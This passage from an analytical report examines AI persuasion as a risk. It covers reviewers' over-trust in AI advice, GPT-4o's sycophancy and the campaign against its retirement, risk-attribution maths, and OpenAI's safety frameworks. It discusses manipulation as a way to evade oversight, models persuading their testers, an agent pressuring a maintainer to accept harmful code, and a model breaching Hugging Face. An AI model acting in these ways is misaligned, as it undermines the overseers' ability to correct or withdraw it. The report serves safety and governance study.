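Three groups of people oversee AI. Reviewers judge individual outputs, such as code a model has written or a payment it proposes. Persuading a reviewer usually changes one output, though reviewers whose ratings help train a model can also influence how it behaves later. Company leaders decide which models to release, with what safeguards, and when to withdraw them, so persuading them can change what hundreds of millions of people use. Legislators, who are chosen by voters, set the rules that companies must follow, and persuading them can change those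 rules for every company for years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight in a loss-of-control scenario, where they operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It includes persuasion among several abilities that would matter in such a scenario. It finds early signs of these abilities in current systems, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that judgement in August 2026.

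### Reviewers who accept the machine's answer

Research on how people treat machine advice suggests that many reviewers would start out too trusting. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people two-choice puzzles in subjects such as physics and probability, then let them discuss five of the puzzles with an AI model and change their answers. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants came to rely on the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. When they didn't reveal it, the inaccurate model persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, and the researchers concluded that a model's record had made no difference.

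Participants' trust was high from the start and fell only when they saw the model make mistakes. In another experiment, they relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%.

The puzzles were so hard that students who tried them beforehand did no better than guessing, which gave participants little reason to defend their first answers. Professional reviewers should know their subject better, but expertise may help them less if they never learn which of their decisions were wrong. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within minutes, but a reviewer who misjudges whether a model is safe may not find out until something goes wrong.

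Good reviewers also have to admit when they don't know, so that somebody can check further. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people would admit this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the third experiment, some also gained money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones, while declining cost nothing.

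| Third experiment | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

People who could consult the AI almost never admitted they didn't know an answer, and they got fewer answers right. In the second experiment, those with the AI and no money at stake were about two and a half times as confident as those without it. Where money was at stake, it was only ten cents a question, far less than a reviewer's job or reputation, so professionals might behave differently. But the researchers had not told the model to persuade anybody, and people deferred to it because an answer was available.

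People also like answers that agree with them. In a live experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. These preferences matter most when developers train models on ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

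The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test with some safeguards switched off, in which an AI agent pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, which shows that reviewers can resist such pressure, but a single refusal is little evidence of how often they would give in.

### Two decisions about GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

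OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it decided to release the update. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company sided with the users, which it later described as "the wrong call". Nobody had set out to mislead OpenAI's leaders, but because the model pleased its users, their feedback favoured releasing it.

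Users of the same model put more direct pressure on OpenAI that August. When the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users, thousands of people protested within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, by someone who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. By that Sunday, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised to bring the model back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed it again.

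Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from X that used the campaign's hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Many also objected that the company had taken away their choice. The posts were all in English and came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers about 57,000 posts, of which 11% concerned collective action and 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. Some of these users were therefore arguing about who should decide when a model is withdrawn, as well as mourning it.

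There is no sign that GPT-4o tried to bring any of this about. The campaign also didn't overturn a safety decision, because OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement, not as a replacement for something dangerous. The company may have responded as any software firm would when paying customers complain about losing a popular feature and can cancel. But a company withdrawing a model for safety reasons could face the same kind of campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

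The campaign delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months and changed its successors in ways that may last longer. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It also said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had shaped the personality of two later models.

### Campaign money and AI law

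Legislators have faced heavy lobbying over AI, but the evidence so far is of persuasion by people, not by AI systems. The largest campaigns came from two groups that spent money on the American elections of November 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation, drew on $125 million from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta planned to spend a further $65 million on state contests.

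Many of the advertisements had little to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes how Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 approach of talking about subjects voters already care about, such as the economy and immigration. The aim was to change who held office rather than what people thought of AI, so an opinion survey about AI would not detect this kind of influence.

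It is hard to tell how much the money achieved. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost the state primary that drew the most attention, after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Byron Donalds became Florida's governor-elect after Leading the Future bought more than $2 million of advertisements supporting him, but he came out in favour of state regulation that its donors opposed. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so the spending had evidently not won the public over.

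Opponents of regulation, however, can succeed without winning over the public. Most federal laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop a bill. Persuading a minority to block a law is much easier than persuading both chambers and a president to pass one, whoever does the persuading. As with misinformation, getting a message to people is harder than writing it, so AI would matter most through an assistant that voters already consult. The assistant's developer would have an interest in how they voted on AI, but the idea that any company would exploit this is speculative.

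### Whether this pathway is different

Persuasion could be more dangerous in AI oversight than in a plot or a coup, partly because the persuader may be the same system that is being supervised. A chemist who distrusts a recruiter can ask a colleague about him, but a reviewer who asks a model to justify its work is relying on the system whose work is in question. Reviewers can also gather evidence that does not depend on how convincing the model is, for example by running the code or measuring the result.

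Oversight also protects against several harms at once, so weakening it can help many kinds of attack, while better recruiting helps only those that need recruits. Suppose five kinds of attack all need help from an AI model, and a company's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to get it. If someone persuades the company to weaken those safeguards so that they stop only 80%, the share of attempts that succeed doubles from 10% to 20% for all five.

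That calculation is a good reason to protect oversight, but it doesn't show that persuasion is the main threat. A software fault or a budget cut that weakened the safeguards by the same amount would do as much harm. A sceptic would expect these ordinary failures to happen first.

Companies already have strong reasons to weaken their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that economic incentives, strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting advantage from moving early all affect where companies deploy AI, and that companies may invest less in safeguards that are slow or expensive to build. A leader who already wants to release a model doesn't need to be persuaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes ways humans could lose control of AI without being manipulated by it, including a deliberate decision to release highly independent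 systems and a gradual shift of economic, cultural and governmental influence to AI.

Persuading human reviewers may also make little difference if a company has too few of them to check most of a model's outputs. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, ten of them harmful, and a careful reviewer catches nine in ten of the harmful outputs he reads. If he reads everything, one gets through. If the model's confident explanations make him less careful and he catches only five in ten, five get through. But if he has time to read only one output in twenty, about 9.6 harmful outputs get through when he is careful and about 9.8 when he is not. In that case, the company would gain far more by checking more outputs than by making its reviewers harder to persuade.

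The experiments on advice support the same conclusion. If people already accept wrong answers from a model that is not trying to persuade them, deliberate persuasion would have less room to make things worse. Much of the danger would come from relying on AI too readily, and the experiments with feedback suggest that telling reviewers quickly about their mistakes would partly remedy this.

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed eight experts, who disagreed widely about which risks of this kind were greatest, largely because they disagreed about how effective AI persuasion would be.

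For now, the sceptics have the better case on routine review, where too little checking and too much trust would let errors through without any persuasion. Persuasion is more likely to decide the outcome when a few people must make a judgement that no test can settle, such as whether to withdraw a popular model that has begun to worry its developers. Even then, its effect would be hard to separate from that of commercial pressure. In April 2025, good test results and satisfied users favoured releasing the GPT-4o update, and only some testers' unease counted against it. A persuasive argument for release would have added to the case for it, and nobody could have worked out afterwards how much the argument had contributed.

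## How to divide the risk between persuasion and the other steps

Even with better records, any estimate of how much a persuasive argument contributed to a decision such as the GPT-4o release would depend partly on the method of dividing credit.

The invented plot that needs a chemist illustrates the difficulty. Its total was 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00006 attacks a year, which is the rate of plots multiplied by the chances of recruiting a chemist, making a working weapon and avoiding detection. Suppose AI persuasion doubles the chance of recruitment to 0.4, and AI technical help doubles the chance that the weapon works to 0.2. Either ability alone would add 0.00006 attacks a year. Both together would quadruple the risk to 0.00024, adding 0.00018.

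The two separate gains account for only 0.00012 of the increase. The other 0.00006 is the interaction, the part that appears only when both abilities improve. It comes from plots in which AI persuades a chemist who would otherwise have refused, and then solves a problem that would otherwise have ruined the weapon. Those attacks need both abilities, so it makes no sense to ask which one caused them.

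### Three ways to assign the credit

An assessor could count persuasion alone by comparing a world where AI improves only recruitment with a world without AI. This method assigns 0.00006 to persuasion and, applied separately, the same amount to technical help. Together, the two assessments leave out a third of the increase because neither includes the interaction between persuasion and technical help.

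The assessor could instead count persuasion last, starting with both abilities and calculating how far the risk would fall without persuasion. It would fall by 0.00012, because technical help makes each extra recruit more dangerous. Technical help also gets 0.00012 when counted last, and the two figures add up to more than the whole increase because both include the interaction.

The Shapley value avoids both errors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. To calculate it, we introduce the abilities one at a time, record how much each adds to the risk, and average the results over every possible order. Persuasion adds 0.00006 if it comes first and 0.00012 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.00009.

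| How the assessor counts | Persuasion | Technical help | Sum | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.00006 | 0.00006 | 0.00012 | 0.00018 |
| Last | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 0.00024 | 0.00018 |
| Shapley value | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |

The gaps widen as AI helps with more steps. If it also doubled the chance of avoiding detection, to 0.6, the total increase in risk would be 0.00042. Adding up the increases from each ability alone would give 0.00018, which is 57% too low, while adding up the increases from each ability when it is introduced last would give 0.00072. The Shapley value would assign 0.00014 to each of the three abilities.

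Only the Shapley value gives shares that add up to the total, but it is often the wrong number for a decision. If a company's model already gives the technical help, releasing a more persuasive version would add 0.00012 to the risk. If neither its model nor any other gave that help, the same release would add 0.00006. The Shapley value of 0.00009 matches neither figure. It suits cases where someone has to divide a fixed total, such as a safety budget or the liability for an accident.

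Assessing each capability separately can also make a dangerous model look acceptable. If a company tolerates up to 0.0001 extra attacks a year, persuasion and technical help are each within the limit, but a model with both exceeds it by 80%. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason to build risk models, since a single capability may fall below the level of concern until an assessor considers it together with another.

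When one ability can replace the other, the errors are reversed. In the earlier version of the plot, where AI could supply the chemist's expertise half the time, that ability alone raised the chance of completing the expertise step from 0.2 to 0.6. Better recruitment alone would raise it from 0.2 to 0.4, and both together would raise it to 0.7. The separate gains add up to 0.6, more than the true gain of 0.5, while the gains from adding each ability after the other add up to only 0.4. An assessor who tests abilities one at a time will understate the risk from those that work together and overstate the risk from those that do the same job.

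Measuring cost instead of probability would remove the interaction, because costs add rather than multiply. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Rodriguez and others for identifying the steps that take up at least 10% of an attacker's resources and estimating how much AI reduces the cost of each. If AI halves a recruiting cost of $40,000 and a technical cost of $60,000, it saves $20,000 on the first and $30,000 on the second, for a total of $50,000. But halving the cost of a plot doesn't necessarily double its chance of success, so dividing the savings between the steps doesn't divide the risk between them.

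### Importance measures from nuclear safety

A serious nuclear accident usually requires several safety systems to fail together, much as an attack requires every step to succeed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern method of estimating such risks to the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The study broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined them into an estimate for the whole reactor. Engineers then developed importance measures, which rank the parts of such a model by how much each affects the total risk. One of these, risk achievement worth, is the source of the ceiling on how much the total can rise when one step becomes more likely to succeed.

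Another measure is the share of a plot's risk that would disappear if a given step never succeeded. It is 100% for recruiting a chemist, because the attack can't happen without one. It is also 100% for making the weapon, avoiding detection, and getting a van if the plotters need one. By this measure, persuasion accounts for all of the risk, but so does every other necessary step, which means the measure can't rank them.

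Comparing the risk with and without recruitment becomes informative when a step has a substitute. Suppose AI can supply the expertise half the time, and the plotters complete the expertise step with probability 0.6 if they also try to recruit an expert and 0.5 if they don't. Recruitment then accounts for 17% of the risk, because the 0.1 difference is 17% of 0.6.

For necessary steps, the Birnbaum measure is more useful. It is the change in total risk for each unit of change in one step's probability, with the other steps held fixed. In a simple product, it equals the other numbers multiplied together:

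Birnbaum measure for recruitment = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003

Birnbaum measure for technical success = 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0006

Raising the chance of technical success by one percentage point would therefore add twice as much risk as doing the same for recruitment. However, multiplying the Birnbaum measure by a realistic improvement gives the added risk, which is larger for recruitment. The improvements in the table are invented, and the first two come from the earlier discussion of limiting steps.

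| Step | Risk lost if the step always fails | Birnbaum measure | Realistic improvement | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled recruit found | 100% | 0.0003 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Weapon works | 100% | 0.0006 | 0.1 to 0.12 | 0.000012 |
| Detection avoided | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.3 to 0.35 | 0.00001 |

If technical help doubles the chance that the weapon works, the Birnbaum measure for recruitment doubles to 0.0006. Because of this interaction, an assessment of persuasion can go out of date when a model gets better at chemistry.

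### One ability in five pathways

Persuasion could contribute to a weapons plot, an epidemic, a coup, a military crisis and a failure to oversee AI. Suppose it adds 0.00004 expected catastrophes a year in each of these five domains, and a company accepts up to 0.0001 in each. Persuasion stays under every limit but adds 0.0002 in total, twice the limit for a single domain.

A company that sets five limits of 0.0001 has in effect accepted a total of 0.0005, perhaps deliberately. But looking at one domain at a time can lead it to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose one safeguard would halve persuasion's contribution in every domain, and another, at the same cost, would remove 0.00006 of technical risk from the weapons domain. The people responsible for weapons would prefer the second, because the first would remove only 0.00002 from their domain, even though it would remove 0.0001 across all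 five.

Errors in the estimates would also be linked across domains. If AI persuaded people three times as well as the company believed, and the added risk rose in proportion, persuasion would add 0.00012 to the risk in every domain, enough to exceed all five limits at once.

The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that AI developers tend to accept or reject risks one by one, often without explicit rules for judging the total. Other industries routinely add risks up, most simply with a weighted sum, but the harms from AI are hard to put on one scale. A weighted sum would have to compare deaths from a pathogen with money lost to hackers and a decline in public trust.

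The opposite error is to count the same incident twice. Suppose AI persuades a laboratory worker to hand over a pathogen and then helps the plotters grow it. A team assessing biological risk and a team assessing manipulation would both include this attack. If each records the full increase of 0.00018 attacks a year, the company's total comes to 0.00036, twice the true figure. Such overlaps are easy to create. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, contains many overlapping entries. One remedy is to list each attack once, under the harm it causes, and to divide the increase in risk among the AI's abilities only within that entry.

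Double counting within a single pathway makes the risk look too small. Suppose the 0.2 chance of finding a recruit already accounts for a one-in-five chance that the chemist refuses. A modeller who adds a separate step called "the chemist agrees", with probability 0.8, counts the possible refusal twice and cuts the estimate by a fifth. Murray and colleagues try to prevent this by leaving out any step whose chance of failure an earlier step already accounts for.

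### What existing risk models estimate

Researchers have begun to replace invented numbers with estimates. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modelling into two tasks: mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. They stress that a score on a capability test is an input to this calculation, not its result. A finding that AI shifts opinions by 13 points is also an input.

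Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk research organisation, get their estimates from experts. They show each expert a problem from a standard test and ask how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if they had an AI model that could solve that problem but nothing harder. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. A computer repeatedly draws values from the resulting ranges and multiplies them across the steps to produce a spread of possible totals.

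The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with reasons for each. They had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one reviewer, in a field with good records.

The method takes a lot of expert time. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. For the other scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is partly circular, because the model making the estimates is the same kind of model as those being assessed.

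Two of the nine scenarios rely on deceiving people. In one, amateur criminals use social engineering to defraud companies, and in the other, attackers use phishing to gain access. The fraud scenario had the largest increase in risk of all nine from the AI available in late 2025. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets.

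This is the closest these models come to estimating the effect of AI persuasion, but the estimate is poor. The researchers found no suitable test of social engineering, so the estimators judged AI's ability to deceive from its results on hacking problems. The scenario also had one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks, so some of the added risk came from sending more messages rather than more convincing ones.

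Other models leave persuasion out. Murray and colleagues describe Righetti's estimates of how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI helped more science students make a dangerous virus. The attacker in that scenario works alone, so he has nobody to recruit. Modellers of persuasion also have no standard list of steps to start from. Cybersecurity has MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, but Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent for harmful manipulation, weapons or loss of control. Two teams modelling the recruitment of a chemist might therefore divide it into different steps and be unable to compare their results.

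Anyone modelling recruitment would also have few cases to learn from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while experts on biological attacks have to reason about attacks that have not happened.

Even with good records, the estimates vary widely. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the added risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 1. If AI persuasion mainly creates new plotters rather than helping existing ones, it would change the number of attackers, the kind of figure experts find hardest to estimate. In two scenarios the estimated risk fell when attackers gained AI. The researchers attribute this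 partly to the simulated experts' belief that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their giving narrower ranges than the baseline figures had. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Another problem is that, according to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume the steps are independent, which is "rarely justified". AI abilities tend to improve together. Suppose next year's AI is equally likely to double the success rates of both recruitment and the technical work or to improve neither. The expected risk is then 2.5 times today's, the average of 4 and 1. A modeller who treats the steps as independent would multiply the average improvements, 1.5 and 1.5, and get 2.25, which understates the increase by a sixth. With three steps, the figures would be 4.5 and about 3.4.

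Modelling the connection between every pair of uncertain numbers takes a lot of work, because a model with five such numbers has ten pairs and a model with ten has 45. The cyberattack study reduces the problem by taking all the numbers in each draw from the same expert, so if that expert expects AI to help with every step, the draw reflects that view at every step.

### Whether such uncertain numbers are useful

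Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare domains or allocate resources. Dividing risk between persuasion and other abilities is one such use. If the estimate of 0.00006 attacks a year could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.000006 to 0.0006. A limit of 0.0001 falls within that range, so nobody could say whether the plot exceeded it.

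Reporting the risk in broad bands would be more honest about the uncertainty, but it can hide how much persuasion adds. If each band covered a factor of ten, such as 0.0001 to 0.001, persuasion could double the risk from 0.00012 to 0.00024 without moving it to a higher band.

Jackson and colleagues offer a better defence of the numbers, which is that a model's rankings can be right even when its totals are badly wrong. Two models might disagree greatly about the damage to expect each year and still agree on which safeguard would prevent most of it. In the chemist example, if plots began ten times as often as the modeller thought, every total would be ten times larger, but the division of risk between persuasion and technical help would stay the same.

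*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a version of the Shapley value that makes this easy to calculate. It divides the logarithm of the risk instead of the risk itself. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the order in which abilities arrive no longer affects the result, and persuasion's share is

share = log(a) / (log(a) + log(b)),

where a is the number by which persuasion multiplies the chance of recruitment and b is the number by which technical help multiplies the chance that the weapon works. When both are 2, the share is 50%. The rate of plots and the chance of avoiding detection don't appear in the formula, so they could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the answer.

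But the formula depends on a, the least certain number in persuasion research. The contests with humans gave ratios of about 1.6, 3.2 or 1, depending on the task and the AI's speed. If those ratios carried over to recruitment, which is doubtful, and technical help doubled the other step, persuasion's share would be 40%, 63% or 0%. Persuasion would matter more than technical help only in the second case, so here even the ranking depends on a.

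Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable order would show that a model is coherent, though the experts could all be wrong in the same way.

How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on how the estimate will be used. Jackson and colleagues argue that comparing a risk with a limit calls for cautious estimates that err on the high side, whereas choosing between safeguards may require only a rough idea of the direction of their effects. Many current models are better suited to the second task because they cover only some of the ways a harm could happen, so they probably give a lower bound on the total risk.

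*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) nevertheless argues that limits should be numerical, so that people can tell when a system is approaching one. Murray and colleagues also point out that numerical predictions are much easier to refute than predictions of "significant" harm. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modellers know they have to revise it. This is more useful for online fraud, where losses accumulate every year, than for chemical plots that begin once a century.

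The most valuable thing to measure about persuasion is therefore a, the factor by which AI multiplies the chance of getting a person's help. A better estimate of how often plots begin would change every total but would not show whether to apply the next safeguard to persuasion or to chemistry.

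## Whether safety frameworks should assess manipulation separately

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set rules for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards and assign who tests the model and who acts on the results. A typical framework divides dangers by subject, such as biological weapons or hacking, and sets a capability threshold for each, meaning a level of ability at which the company must add safeguards. Manipulation fits this structure badly because it can do harm by itself and can also contribute to harms in other subjects.

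### How OpenAI moved persuasion

OpenAI at first treated persuasion as a leading danger. In a statement for the US Senate, OpenAI's Aleksander Madry named "individualized persuasion" among four priority areas of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) then listed persuasion as one of four categories to track, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Around the same time, according to The Decoder, Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

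The framework rated persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders.

| Level | The model is as persuasive as | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, or a talk with an ordinary person | Like hiring a huge, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Someone who can bring about change across a country | Could dramatically affect elections |
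| Critical | Nobody alive: it can get almost anyone to act against their own interest | Could control states and extract secrets |

OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. The company admitted that the levels were speculative, and the upper ones would have been hard to apply. The AI that beat champion debaters in 2026 was much more persuasive than a typical person. But the contest doesn't show whether it was as persuasive as someone who can change a country, because nobody has tested such a person in an experiment.

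This version covered manipulation both as an enabler and as a standalone harm. OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion, and gave scams and fraudulent emails aimed at one person as examples of misuse. It described the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. It also said that the categories were likely to interact and that it had separated them partly for convenience.

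In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It explained that persuasion risks did not fit its new criteria and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead rely on its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

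OpenAI moved parts of the old category elsewhere. Social engineering became one ability within long-range autonomy, a "research category", meaning an area OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. Deception by a model trying to get around its safeguards went into another research category. But long-range autonomy covers only models that act without human direction, so it excludes cases where a plotter asks a model to write the false safety inspector's script. The biological and chemical category might still cover such a plot. OpenAI's biological tests include a stage where attackers acquire materials, and tricking a supplier could belong there, but the example OpenAI published is ordering them online.

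OpenAI brought manipulation back into its published frameworks in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, had reported concern among some members of the European Parliament that a draft of the EU's code of practice made tests for disinformation voluntary. The final code made it compulsory to assess harmful manipulation, which it defines to cover influence on large populations and on people who make high-stakes decisions.

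OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", but all its examples are campaigns aimed at the public, such as election interference. A forged message to one commander would fit the European definition more clearly than it would fit these examples. For hacking, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets three tiers of ability. It does neither for manipulation, and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable partly by reviewing the tiers, so it has no comparable way to judge the risk from manipulation.

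### A rewrite that has yet to appear

In May OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, but in August it announced that it would change the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to have reached the highest level on its cybersecurity scale. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the change a rewrite. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July.

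OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its safety framework by the end of November 2026. It still judged Astra by the existing framework in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and was still working on how to codify its new practices in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated another model under its safety framework on 5 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) concentrates on containing and monitoring models.

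These announcements mostly concern models that escape control, so the rewrite may not bring persuasion back. On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits for the industry, the first of which would depend on how reliably developers can monitor a model (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI also suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity would be a poor guide to persuasion, which in the 2025 political experiments depended more on post-training than on computing power.

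On 29 October, OpenAI changed its Model Spec, to which it had moved part of the problem of manipulation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version has five core values, including human agency, and that under it models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the new version.

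### The dispute over the removal

Experts disagreed about the 2025 decision as soon as OpenAI announced it. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now leave persuasion to society and regulators or cover it in its usage rules. He said it was too early to know how this would work in politics, where AI's ability to persuade was still disputed. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments.

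An AI safety researcher who could not speak publicly defended OpenAI, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than the risk of a weapons attack or a cyberattack, so rules on use seemed a reasonable way to handle it. The experiments on opinion and behaviour support his point that persuasion is hard to evaluate. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models begin to approach it.

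The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the most detailed criticism, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that OpenAI could deal with moderately persuasive models elsewhere, and that society has to do part of the work. His objection concerned the old "critical" level, at which a model can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. He argued that no response by society could cope with such a model, which could also persuade its testers that it was not dangerous. He wanted OpenAI to track the ability long before that point, at least as a research category.

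Mowshowitz also argued that only one of OpenAI's criteria could exclude persuasion, the requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He thought even that one did not exclude it, because people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the harm. This resembles Kokotajlo's argument about ideologies that nobody wishes to leave. The argument is strong for a model that keeps talking to the people it has persuaded, but weaker for a single conversation, since most of the AI's effect in the debating contest had disappeared ten months later. In its own explanation, OpenAI also pointed to another criterion, saying that the framework covers only harms that meet a specific definition of "severe".

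### Five criteria, applied twice

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria. It never published its verdict on persuasion for each criterion, so the verdicts in the table are interpretations of the evidence. They depend on whether manipulation causes the harm by itself or is one step in causing some other harm.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Standalone harm | Enabler |
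|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | Disputed | Yes, for some plots |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | No | Partly |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Rarely | Yes |
| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost, or for that attacker | Probably | Uncertain |
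| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot put right | Usually not | Yes |

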